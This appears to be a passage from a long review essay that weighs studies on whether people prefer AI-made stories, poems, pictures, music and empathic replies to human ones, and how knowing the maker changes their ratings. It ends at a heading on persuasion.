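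The quiz is weak evidence that blind readers prefer AI writing. People chose to take it, so they may not resemble readers in general. They knew from the headline that it compared how well AI and humans write, and some were presumably trying to spot the AI. With 86,000 independent answers, the margin of error from the choice of readers is about a third of a percentage point, but that doesn't account for the choice of passages. If the editors had picked slightly duller or slightly better human passages, the result could easily have moved by more than the four points that separate 54% from a tie. The quiz does make it hard to argue that newspaper readers find AI prose repellent when they don't know which passage is which.

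Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a more careful experiment on short stories, published as *Bot or not* in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. It had 1,682 adult participants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, though the preprint's abstract gives 1,498. Each person read one of six stories, three by human authors and three that ChatGPT wrote on similar themes.

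The AI stories got higher average ratings, both for quality and for how engaging readers found them, but the ratings were not blind. The researchers told every reader that the story came from a person or from ChatGPT, and for some readers this was false. In the preprint's design, they gave each label to half the readers, which is a reasonable way to separate the effect of the story from that of the label. If both labels are equally common for human and AI stories, a prejudice against AI lowers both averages by about the same amount, so the two can still be compared. Readers rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them, so the top scores went to AI stories falsely labeled as human.

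Two follow-up experiments asked 905 people to read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and pick out the human one. About 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentions only the lower figure. The preprint correctly says that people did no better than chance in either experiment, but the 40% suggests that they did worse than chance in one. If about half of the 905 people were in that experiment, guessing would be very unlikely to produce a result that low. As with the poems, many readers probably liked the AI's story better and took this as a sign that a person wrote it.

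The Villanova experiment has the same limitation as the quiz because it used only six stories, with hundreds of readers for each. Three human stories are too few to represent human fiction. A study of 300 stories with a few readers each would better show whether readers generally like AI stories more.

### Which humans lost?

The claim that AI beat human writers leaves out how skilled those writers were, which varies greatly between tests. The least skilled are novices. *Creative Writing and AI* (Park, 2026) describes a 2024 student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which accepted work by people, by AI and by both together. Three literature scholars read 41 short stories without knowing how the students had made them. The four stories written entirely by AI landed in the middle of the ranking. The winner was a collaboration. The student asked Claude what a robot would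 find interesting about stargazing, built a plot from the answers and wrote a draft in Chinese and English. She then had Claude translate and embellish the draft, and revised the result.

Most of the entrants had been writing fiction for less than a year, so in early 2024 these judges considered stories by an AI working alone about as good as a typical beginner's. Their ratings also didn't depend on identifying which stories were AI-written. All three felt certain that one odd story about seafood was largely AI-written, but a student had written all of it.

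Chakrabarty and colleagues tested AI against stronger writers. They came from competitive programmes, and several have since won fellowships or book contracts. But they had to imitate other authors, and a novelist who has spent years developing her own voice, which the assignment didn't let her use, may be no better than average at sounding like Han Kang. Han Kang's own passage appeared in the style test as the model to match, and no reader judged whether the AI's version was better than hers. The experiment found that AI beats trained writers at pastiche. That result is impressive, and economically important for authors whose style sells their books, but it is far from showing that AI outscores the best human work.

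The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, compared four very short stories by ChatGPT with four by himself, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron. The four authors wrote in their own voices and have sold about 15 million books between them. Visitors to Lawrence's blog rated the stories without knowing who wrote which. An AI story got the highest rating, and the AI stories also had the higher average. One of the four authors tried the test and listed two AI stories as the best two.

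Lawrence says that this was not rigorous science. The voters were whoever turned up, and their numbers fell from about 3,000 on the first story to 1,129 on the last. The AI beat famous writers, but Lawrence points out that these authors write long novels, usually in series, and that stories of about 350 words are not their strength. The audience also doesn't much like stories that short. Several commenters who write or read a lot of very short fiction thought none of the eight was especially good, which fits the scores, mostly around three stars.

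There is even less evidence on how AI compares with literary masters. Porter and Machery's rating experiment used poems by some of the most admired poets in English, but most of the judges probably had little interest in poetry. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 people read two stories made with GPT-4o and one by the celebrated novelist Alberto Moravia. That is too few readers and too few stories to settle whether AI writes better than Moravia.

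*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026) used two automatic measures of inventiveness to score haiku, plot synopses and very short stories. One estimates how far apart the ideas in a text are, and the other how hard the text is to compress. Humans outscored the models in at least some of this writing, and raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its word choices less predictable, raised its scores. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current models. No readers judged the texts, so they might still prefer the AI's writing. A text that jumps between unrelated ideas would score well on the first measure, but many readers would stop reading it.

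So far, AI has beaten only writers who were at a disadvantage because they were inexperienced, had to imitate someone, were working in an unfamiliar form, or were judged by readers with no patience for difficult work. A fair test against the best would ask accomplished short-story writers or poets to do what they do best, and have committed readers of the form judge the results blind. These experiments don't rule out an AI win in such a test. The fine-tuned models' narrow win among trained readers is some reason to take that possibility seriously, especially since the underlying model dates from 2024.

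### From 450 words to a whole book

All these tests used short work, and AI won most convincingly in those where the work was very short. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend using brief excerpts, arguing that they isolate the voice, style and quality that a writer must sustain in longer work. They admit that models at the time could not keep a narrative coherent over thousands of words without help, though they expect this to change.

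The word "sustain" is the problem, because a contest between excerpts doesn't measure how distant parts of a book fit together. A 90,000-word novel is as long as 200 of these excerpts, but 200 good passages make a good novel only if they fit together. What happens in chapter 20 has to fit what happened in chapter 2. An excerpt judged alone has no other passage to contradict, whereas 200 passages form 19,900 pairs, any of which could clash. Suspense, character development and an ending that the reader has been waiting for also depend on relations between distant parts.

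Repetition is a related problem. Suppose a model ends three passages in ten with a wistful image of fading light. Someone who reads one excerpt sees this at most once and may find it lovely, but someone who reads the whole novel sees it about 60 times. A habit that wins votes in a short test could therefore ruin a book, and the win rates would not reflect this because each reader in these experiments saw only a few passages.

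Lawrence also thinks length matters. He believes humans would have won every time in a contest of 20,000-word novellas, and he chose tiny stories to find the point where the outcome was in doubt. That is sensible test design, but it means his result marks roughly where AI had caught up in 2025 and isn't an overall score. In his first test, two years earlier, the human writers did better overall at about the same length. Two informal contests with different stories are thin evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the length at which people reliably win is increasing.

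A person can already get around the model's weakness at long works by planning the plot, generating a passage at a time, and cutting whatever doesn't fit. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that 100,000 words of unedited text from a fine-tuned model cost a median of $81, not counting that human steering and editing, compared with $25,000 for their human writers. Books made this way would be joint work by a person and an AI, like the winning story in the Santa Barbara contest. If readers came to prefer them, that wouldn't show whether an AI alone could write a novel that people like better than a human one.

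## Do viewers prefer AI pictures, and does knowing the maker change that?

Length is not a problem with pictures, because a viewer can take in the whole work at once. The best-known test of AI pictures is the AI Art Turing Test, an online quiz that the blogger Scott Alexander set his readers in autumn 2024. About 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 from image generators, and judged who had made each one. The median score was 60%, when guessing would get 50%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, AI had made the two pictures that people most often named as their favourite, and six of the top ten.

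The AI's lead was smaller than this suggests. People picking favourites at random would have chosen an AI picture 52% of the time, because 26 of the 50 were made by AI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of 9,152 people who named a favourite and found that 55.6% chose an AI picture. The sample is too large for the difference to be due to chance in who answered, but using a few different pictures could have erased it. Most of the best-loved AI images were Impressionist, and the only human Impressionist painting was an unpopular Gauguin. Without the Impressionist pictures, human works take the top two places and AI works take four of the top ten.

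Alexander also wrote on Astral Codex Ten that people who loathed AI art still preferred it when they didn't know which pictures were AI. He based this on the pictures this group chose most often. Chen and colleagues found that 47% of the whole group had an AI favourite, below the 52% expected by chance, so these people leaned slightly towards the human pictures.

Alexander selected both the human and the AI pictures. For the human ones, he looked for prestigious works but avoided text, tangled limbs and pop art, which AI did badly at the time. For the AI ones, he used images from AI art hobbyists, threw out those with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided the style most people associate with chatbots. Selecting both was reasonable, since comparing hand-picked AI images with random human ones would prove little. But people selected the AI images twice, first the hobbyists who chose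 what to submit and then Alexander.

### Blind tests with stricter controls

Alexander's readers knew that about half the pictures were AI and were trying to spot them. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues didn't mention AI to the 127 students whose preferences they tested. Each student saw 50 pairs, each with a real painting and an image in the same artist's style from DALL·E 2, a 2022 model, and clicked on the one they liked more. They preferred the AI images (Cohen's d = 0.48), which means the average student's share of AI choices was about half a standard deviation above an even split. If these shares followed a normal distribution, roughly two thirds of the students chose the AI picture more often than not.

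A separate group of 137 students tried to pick out the AI image in each pair and did slightly better than chance. The AI images they found easiest to spot tended to be the ones the first group liked most, so mistaking AI images for human work doesn't explain the first group's preference for them.

The human paintings were weaker competition here than in Alexander's test. Van Hees and colleagues used lesser-known works by famous painters, chosen because they were typical of the painter rather than because they were good. DALL·E 2 produced several images for each prompt, and the researchers kept those that best matched the painter's style. Each picture was only 200 pixels square, which hides brushwork and favours pictures that look good at a glance. The experiment shows that students liked selected AI images more than thumbnails of minor paintings, but not that they would prefer AI images to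 the painters' best work.

AI lost to people when everyone worked from the same starting point and nobody picked the best results. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025), 27 visual artists and 26 other people each drew pictures they had imagined from abstract shapes, one per shape. A Stable Diffusion model, which the researchers had trained further on these drawings, worked from the same shapes. The 255 raters, who didn't know where the pictures came from, rated the artists' highest, the non-artists' second and the AI's lowest. When the researchers added a human participant's idea to the prompt, the AI's pictures were rated about as highly as the non-artists'. The model was already old and sketching probably didn't suit it, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It does suggest that human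 ideas and human selection may explain some of AI's wins elsewhere.

Viewers who don't know the maker can also favor AI pictures on one quality and human pictures on another. In *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* (2026), viewers at both levels of expertise rated AI paintings higher for expressiveness, but the AI paintings scored lower on cultural authenticity.

Clicks are a harsher measure of advertisements than ratings, because an advertisement succeeds if people click on it. Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The power of generative marketing*, report that AI images achieved click-through rates up to 50% higher than a human-made image. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an AI system that beat both human designers and a second AI model built purely to make attractive pictures. The more effective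 advertisement is evidently not always the more attractive one, so these results shouldn't count as evidence that AI makes better art.

### Ten seconds of music

AI music has also won a large blind test. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) played pairs of ten-second instrumental clips to more than 2,500 people and asked which they preferred. Two versions of the commercial generator Suno, and its rival Udio, ranked above the human tracks. The researchers chose the human tracks from a research collection of 55,000 to match descriptions of genre and mood, and nobody selected the best clips on either side. The test therefore compared AI music with ordinary recordings rather than the best ones, and ten seconds is too short to show whether a piece develops.

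More demanding listeners have been less favourable to machine-made music. He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, review 18 listening studies. In two small ones, 50 musically knowledgeable people generally rated human classical pieces above algorithmic ones, and 32 progressive-metal fans generally preferred human compositions. Musical training doesn't guarantee that listeners can recognise AI work, however. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 trained listeners to guess whether short melodies were composed by a human or an AI, and the guesses were only very weakly related to the truth.

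### The same picture with a different label

In label experiments, researchers keep the picture the same and change only what they tell people about its maker. AI made all the pictures in *Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), and people in a pretest couldn't reliably tell them from human paintings. In the first experiment, 65 people rated pairs of pictures on a seven-point scale, with one picture labelled human and the other AI. The researchers swapped the labels for some participants, so that each picture appeared equally often under both. Pictures averaged 5.29 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label, a difference of 0.42 points (d about 0.42). The researchers acknowledge that showing the two labels side by side probably made the effect larger.

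*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports a similar experiment with 119 people and 28 images, in which the overall penalty was only 0.18 points. The effect size (d = 0.51) looks bigger because it divides the average gap by how much the gap varied from person to person, so it shows that the penalty was consistent rather than large. By this measure, the penalty was greatest for how expensive the picture seemed (d = 0.57) and also substantial for how skilful it seemed (d = 0.48).

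The penalty for an AI label is larger for meaning than for beauty. de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled many label experiments and found a moderate penalty on judgments of meaning, which include profundity, creativity and skill. The penalty was small for emotion and value, including beauty and liking, and for basic visual qualities such as colour, though only six studies measured the latter. The effect also varied a good deal. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that it was weaker among younger people and stronger in online studies than in laboratories or galleries. Many of the experiments also presented AI as an independent artist, which is not how most artists use it.

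People also think AI art is worth less money. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, *Defending humankind* found that people saw the same work as less creative when it was labeled as AI-made, and so felt less awe. They also said they would be less likely to buy a poster with that label, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable if they are*. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a study in which human and AI pictures produced similar emotional responses, but people thought the human ones were worth more. However, participants had no money at stake when they said whether they would buy a poster, so sales would be better evidence.

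The label can matter more than the real maker. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played 300 people eight short pieces, half composed by humans and half by AI, and varied the labels independently of who composed each piece. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labeled as human and 50% of those labeled as AI. Who actually composed the music made no detectable difference. An AI label doesn't always weaken the response to music, though. He and Sun describe an experiment in which 64 people heard AI pop songs and reported more positive emotion when the songs were labeled as AI.

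### Is the label effect a bias?

Whether it is a mistake to rate a picture lower because AI made it depends on what the viewer is judging. Who made a picture can't change how bright its colours are, so rating them as less bright is a mistake. But people who learn that a computer made a picture in seconds have good reason to think that less skill went into it. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) cites experiments in which learning about an artist's history, intentions or skills also changed how people judged human art.

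Wang and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people mostly arrive at the label penalty by thinking about the picture, rather than through snap prejudice. Some students saw each picture for half a second while holding a four-digit number in mind. Others had at least five seconds and were told to reflect. The label effect was 0.11 points in the hurried group and 0.45 in the reflective one. However, the instructions may have encouraged the penalty by telling the reflective group to consider the picture's intended meaning, which comes close to asking whether its maker could intend anything.

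In the third experiment, the researchers gave some people a description of about 30 words with each picture. It covered the picture's visible forms and possible mood but not its maker, and it reduced the label effect. If viewers had been marking the picture down only because nobody had achieved anything by making it, the description shouldn't have helped. Some of the penalty therefore seems to come from people not looking for meaning they could have found, which is closer to bias.

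### Does a work's origin belong to its value?

Philosophers argued about this long before image generators existed, mostly by discussing forgeries. In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), Denis Dutton argued that a work of art is partly a performance, so judging it includes judging what somebody achieved. He imagined a listener who is dazzled by a recording of Liszt until a friend explains that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. The sound hasn't changed, but the listener was admiring a feat that never happened. If Dutton is right, an AI label corrects a similar mistake, although the person who wrote the prompt and chose the result may deserve some credit.

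One reply to Dutton is that we can admire the maker and the work separately. A climber achieves more than someone who takes a helicopter to the summit, but both see the same view. Dutton's example works well because speed is part of what people admire in a virtuoso pianist. It is less clear that someone enjoying a painting of a café is admiring the painter's skill.

Arthur Danto, in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), imagined a row of identical red canvases. One depicts the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed it, another is a Moscow landscape called *Red Square*, and another is just a surface with red paint on it. They differ in what they are about, so what a work is can't depend only on how it looks. This seems right, but works can differ in meaning without differing in merit. Danto also chose nearly blank canvases, where the title and history have to supply almost all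 the meaning. The most popular picture in Alexander's test was an AI image of a riverside café, and people presumably liked it mostly for how it looked.

Nelson Goodman argues in *Languages of Art* (1968) that even if you can't tell an original from a copy today, knowing that they differ gives you a reason to look harder, and you may one day see the difference. The standard example is Han van Meegeren, whose fake Vermeers fooled experts in the 1930s. In *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, Sumner calls himself a mediocre critic but says he can now spot the difference easily.

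An artist who tried an early version of Alexander's test made a similar criticism of *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a ruined gateway. She said that its arches trail off and its ornaments don't look like anything, and that a human artist who didn't know what the details should be would have left them vague. Professional artists averaged 66% on the test, so experience seems to help a little.

But Goodman's argument implies only that there may be a difference to find, not that the difference makes the human work better. The students in the DALL·E 2 experiment tended to like AI images more when they were easier to recognise. In Chen and colleagues' data, 78% of the people who chose *Ancient Gate* as their favourite thought AI had made it.

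On the other side, the critic Clive Bell held in *Art* (1914) that only lines, colours and their relations matter to a picture's value as art. Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that a forgery may be dishonest and unoriginal without being any worse to look at. This view is attractive because we naturally suspect snobbery when a critic praises a picture, then finds it feeble once it is credited to someone else.

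Kendall Walton's *Categories of Art* (1970) probably contains the best objection. Walton imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", versions of Picasso's *Guernica* whose surfaces bulge out in different ways. Picasso's picture looks violent to us, but it would look cold and lifeless to people used to guernicas, because they would mostly notice how flat it is. So what we see in a picture depends on what kind of thing we take it to be, and Walton thought that facts about its origin help determine which way of seeing it is correct. Someone who mistakes an AI image for an oil painting may see bold brushwork in it even though no one used a brush.

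Walton's argument that viewers need to know what kind of thing they are looking at is hard to dismiss. But it isn't a reason to prefer human work as such, because an AI image could still be an excellent example of its own kind.

### What a blind win is worth

*Humans versus AI* (2023) distinguishes art as a physical stimulus from art as a way of communicating human experience. If viewers prefer an AI picture without knowing who made it, that is good evidence of its quality as a physical stimulus. But if a judge's standard also covers communicating human experience, a blind test leaves out part of what that judge grades, and winning it is not enough to meet the whole standard.

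People still guess who made a picture when the maker's name is hidden. In Alexander's test, Chen and colleagues found that people thought a human had made their favourite picture 77% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures only 55% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.78 between how much listeners liked 76 AI songs and how human the songs seemed. People may take beauty as a sign of a human maker, or they may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it. If the second happens at all, some AI pictures won votes partly because people wrongly believed a human had made them. This is less of a problem in experiments that never mention AI.

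An AI picture that wins a blind test would still win after disclosure only if its lead were larger than the label effect. With a label effect of 0.4 points, a picture that led by 0.3 would lose once people knew who made it. The AI poems led by about one point, so they would have narrowly kept their lead after their label effect of 0.8. The preference for AI pictures in Alexander's test was small and probably would not have lasted. In *AI in disguise*, Hartmann analysed more than 16 billion views of real advertisements and found that those with AI images got more clicks only when viewers couldn't tell that the images were AI.

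## Are AI replies rated more empathetic than those of people trained to help?

One of the first tests of AI empathy compared ChatGPT with doctors. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a public forum where health professionals volunteer answers and moderators check their credentials. They put each question to ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks after its release, and removed phrases that revealed the answer came from an AI. Three clinicians then compared each ChatGPT answer with a doctor's answer from the forum. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

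The doctors were a weak comparison group for empathy, because they were answering strangers for free and averaged 52 words to ChatGPT's 211. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor's answer was reasonable but not warm. It began "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye after any such accident and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident and continued for three paragraphs.

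The blinding was probably weak too. The clinicians who judged the answers were co-authors of the paper, and a long, polite answer that opens with sympathy is easy to recognise as a chatbot's. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared doctors' and a chatbot's answers to questions about medicines, and the doctors did better. Evaluators at three levels of expertise identified the chatbot's answers 98.6% to 100% of the time.

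In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed 65 of the same exchanges to 1,454 American adults. Each person read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told some people that a doctor had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, whether or not it was true.

| Average empathy rating | Told a doctor wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
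|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctors' answers | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The real author changed the rating by about one point, and the label changed it by about 0.3. Coders who didn't know that AI was involved then looked for what set the answers apart. The largest difference was in how hurried they sounded. On a three-point scale, the doctors scored 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. ChatGPT also did more to acknowledge people's feelings, but that gap was smaller (1.81 against 1.19). Much of the difference in empathy ratings may therefore reflect the doctors' lack of time, which doesn't constrain a chatbot. Patients benefit from unhurried answers, but the result doesn't show whether ChatGPT would still be rated above a doctor who had half an hour to write.

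Newer models are still rated above doctors' forum replies. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and assessors rated the doctors' replies worse in every respect except references. The assessors were less satisfied with GPT-5's empathy than with Gemini's, even though GPT-5 is the newer model.

### Fifteen studies together

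*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the two, and AI was rated more empathetic in 13. The figures from 13 of the studies, though not the same 13, could be pooled, and in those AI scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

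The results varied far more than chance would explain. AI led patient relations officers answering complaints by 2.08 standard deviations but trailed dermatologists by 0.99. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question about how empathetic the reply was. The one study with an established questionnaire compared GPT-3.5 with neurologists and found that AI led by only 0.15 standard deviations. I wouldn't rely on it much, because it covered just four patient emails and used the weaker model, but it gives reason to suspect that better measurement would shrink AI's average lead.

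Length also matters. In one study, ChatGPT's full answers were rated more empathetic than those of a plastic surgery team, but its brief answers had no clear lead. Only two studies used clinicians who were replying to their own patients and had access to the patients' records. AI was rated higher in one of these and lower than dermatologists in the other. Raters in all 15 studies judged written text, so a doctor's voice and manner could not affect the ratings.

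### People chosen or trained for compassion

Humans had a better chance in the four experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Altogether, 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with a human reply and a reply from GPT-4. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five people the researchers had chosen from a group of ten for their compassionate writing. In the last two, they came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. The researchers used every reply they generated with GPT-4.

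When participants didn't know who wrote each reply, they preferred GPT-4's to the selected writers' 68% of the time and to the crisis responders' 74% of the time. When the replies were accurately labeled, these figures fell to 57% and 62%. AI's lead in compassion was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

The crisis responders scored no better than the selected amateurs when the researchers compared the two directly. It seems more likely that the test didn't measure what their training adds than that the training adds little. The responders were volunteers trained to hold phone conversations with distressed people, but in this test they wrote a single note to a fictional person.

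*Empathy on Demand* (2026) found a similar pattern in replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment. AI replies averaged 5.22 for encouraging the person to act, compared with 3.61 for experts' replies and 3.67 for non-experts'. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports that readers also rated AI-written therapy excerpts as more empathetic than a real therapist's, but the experiment used only three transcripts each from the AI and the therapist.

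### When the person in need is the judge

An onlooker can tell whether a reply sounds kind, but only the person who needed help knows whether it made her feel better. If AI's replies are as formulaic as *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes, an onlooker who reads just one may never notice, but someone who confides in a chatbot every night probably will.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation of their own and then gave them a reply. AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

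*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that AI kept a small lead in the last of four experiments, in which replies were accurately labelled as human or AI. The researchers asked 148 people to describe six situations for which they would appreciate empathy, and to choose a human or an AI to answer each one. Most people later received one reply of each kind. They rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard. However, people received AI replies only for situations where they had chosen an AI.

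Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They also let people choose a partner, but then assigned one at random and told them which one they had. The pairs chatted by text for five minutes about a recent emotional experience. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human listeners were other participants with the same instructions to be supportive.

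Among the 944 people whose ratings counted, those who asked for AI and got it rated their partner's empathy about 0.7 points higher than those who asked for AI but got a human. People who asked for a human but got AI did not rate its empathy clearly higher than a human's, though they were somewhat more satisfied with the conversation. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to come from the people rating the replies rather than the replies themselves.

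The human helpers in the last two studies were paid online workers or fellow participants, not professionals, so we can't infer from those studies whether a person in distress would rate AI above a trained counsellor.

Low expectations may explain some of AI's high ratings. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 people on support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from AI, and this improved their well-being. They also expected less empathy from AI, so it exceeded their expectations more than human helpers did, which made its support seem more effective.

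The relief from being judged is a real benefit. The second effect is less impressive, because it suggests that people rate AI more leniently. Raveendhran and Foulk concede that expectations may change as people get used to AI, and the advantage could then shrink.

### The same words from a human

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies to participants' emotional situations, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. People rated identical replies as more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions, when they thought a human was responsible. Some people suspected that their supposed human had used AI, which also lowered their ratings.

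The penalty depended on what kind of empathy the reply offered. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, replies that showed an understanding of the person's situation scored almost the same under either label. Replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings, or caring about them, scored higher when they seemed to come from a human. This makes sense because readers can tell from the words alone whether a reply shows an understanding of why they are upset, while "I feel your pain" is a claim about the writer that is more believable from a person than from a program.

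Labelling advice as AI-assisted also lowers its empathy ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled "human + AI" as no more empathetic than advice labelled "AI", and both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below advice labelled "human". They also thought the AI-labelled advice was less reliable, so some of the difference in empathy ratings probably reflects a general distrust of AI rather than a judgment about empathy.

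*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) is an exception. In this study, participants preferred AI's relationship advice to human advice however the advice was labelled, which challenges the idea that people are biased against AI content. But 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label.

### Choosing the reply one rates lower

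*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes "two dueling effects and a paradox". People rate AI's language as more empathetic than human language, but they rate any text as less empathetic when they think AI wrote it. The paradox is that they still prefer human empathy, even when they rate AI's more highly or have to wait for a human. Ong and Goldenberg wrote the review with Michael Inzlicht, who has praised empathic AI, and Anat Perry, who has argued that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy, so the two sides evidently agree on much of the evidence.

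People can strongly prefer human replies. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (BFHU, 2025) reports that participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately. In Wenger and colleagues' four experiments, people chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, yet AI's replies got higher ratings in all four.

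I think this is less paradoxical than it looks. The people in Wenger and colleagues' experiments rated only the replies they had chosen, so when they picked a human, they never saw what AI would have written. Shi and colleagues gave AI replies to some people who had asked for a human, and those people didn't find them clearly more empathetic, so people who ask for a human may be right about what will suit them.

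In Shi and colleagues' first three studies, however, between 63% and 76% of participants preferred to share their experience with AI rather than a stranger. The researchers suggest that people worry more about being judged in a live conversation than in a single message. People may also think of a friend or therapist when asked about a "human" rather than a stranger.

These preferences can change in five minutes. Judging by the group sizes, 62% of the people who ended up talking to a human had originally asked for AI, but afterwards only 45.5% wanted AI next time. Among those who talked to AI, the figure went from 68% to 70%. The people who talked to a human found the stranger much less judgmental than they expected, which may be why so many changed their minds. But in a 28-day study of 981 people, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, daily conversations with ChatGPT moved people's preferences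 towards AI and away from humans, though only when the conversations became personal.

### Words, comfort or concern

People also disagree about what these judges are grading. Empathy could mean the kindness and understanding a reply expresses, which an onlooker can assess. It could mean the support the recipient feels, which only the recipient can report. Or it could mean actual concern from whoever is replying, in which case a judge who feels cared for can be wrong. Mark Davis, a psychologist, complained in an interview with the Association for Psychological Science that "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees". He wants researchers to specify what AI is supposed to provide.

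*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, focuses on whether AI's words leave people feeling understood and cared for, leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. If they do, the paper argues, AI could relieve a lot of suffering. Human helpers get tired, avoid strangers' pain and favour their own group. ChatGPT showed none of these failings in the authors' trials, but the trials were informal and so are weak evidence that it is impartial. The argument that people confide more readily in a machine has better support, and Shi and colleagues' results fit it.

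Garriy Shteynberg, Jodi Halpern and others objected in 2024, in *Does It Matter If Empathic AI Has No Empathy?*, that people want somebody to care about them, and that simulated empathy is no substitute, however comforting it is. A related argument is that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort, while a chatbot gives up nothing by replying. A friend who stays up to listen shows that you matter to her, and may also be there the next time you need help.

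Wenger and colleagues' results support part of the argument about effort, since people rated replies as more empathetic when they thought more effort had gone into them. But they thought AI had made more effort than the humans had. Perhaps they took the question to mean how much work a person would have needed to write the same reply. If they meant it literally, part of AI's high score comes from a mistaken belief about how much effort AI made.

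If empathy requires actual concern, some human replies don't qualify either. A crisis worker on her tenth call of the night may respond well while feeling mostly tired, and a stranger paid to write one message won't become a friend. Defenders of human empathy could answer that the stranger might care, and that people value that possibility. This would explain why someone would wait weeks for a human reply that may be less well written. It would also mean that an AI without feelings couldn't overcome the preference for human replies by writing better.

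People can feel supported without getting better, whoever provides the support. In the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, Inzlicht himself doubts that chatbots can provide the deeper care that gets to the root of a mental health disorder. Ratings collected right after a conversation can't show whether he is right, and an AI may be rated highly for agreeing with someone who needed to hear they were wrong.

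Inzlicht and colleagues also insist that people should know when a machine is comforting them, but telling them lowers the ratings. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the highest empathy score went to ChatGPT's answers when readers believed that a doctor had written them. The score was 0.35 points lower when the answers were correctly labeled as ChatGPT's. That is a real loss for someone who cares only about feeling supported, but the extra points were undeserved if the reader wanted a doctor's concern.

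## Does AI persuade people better than expert persuaders do?

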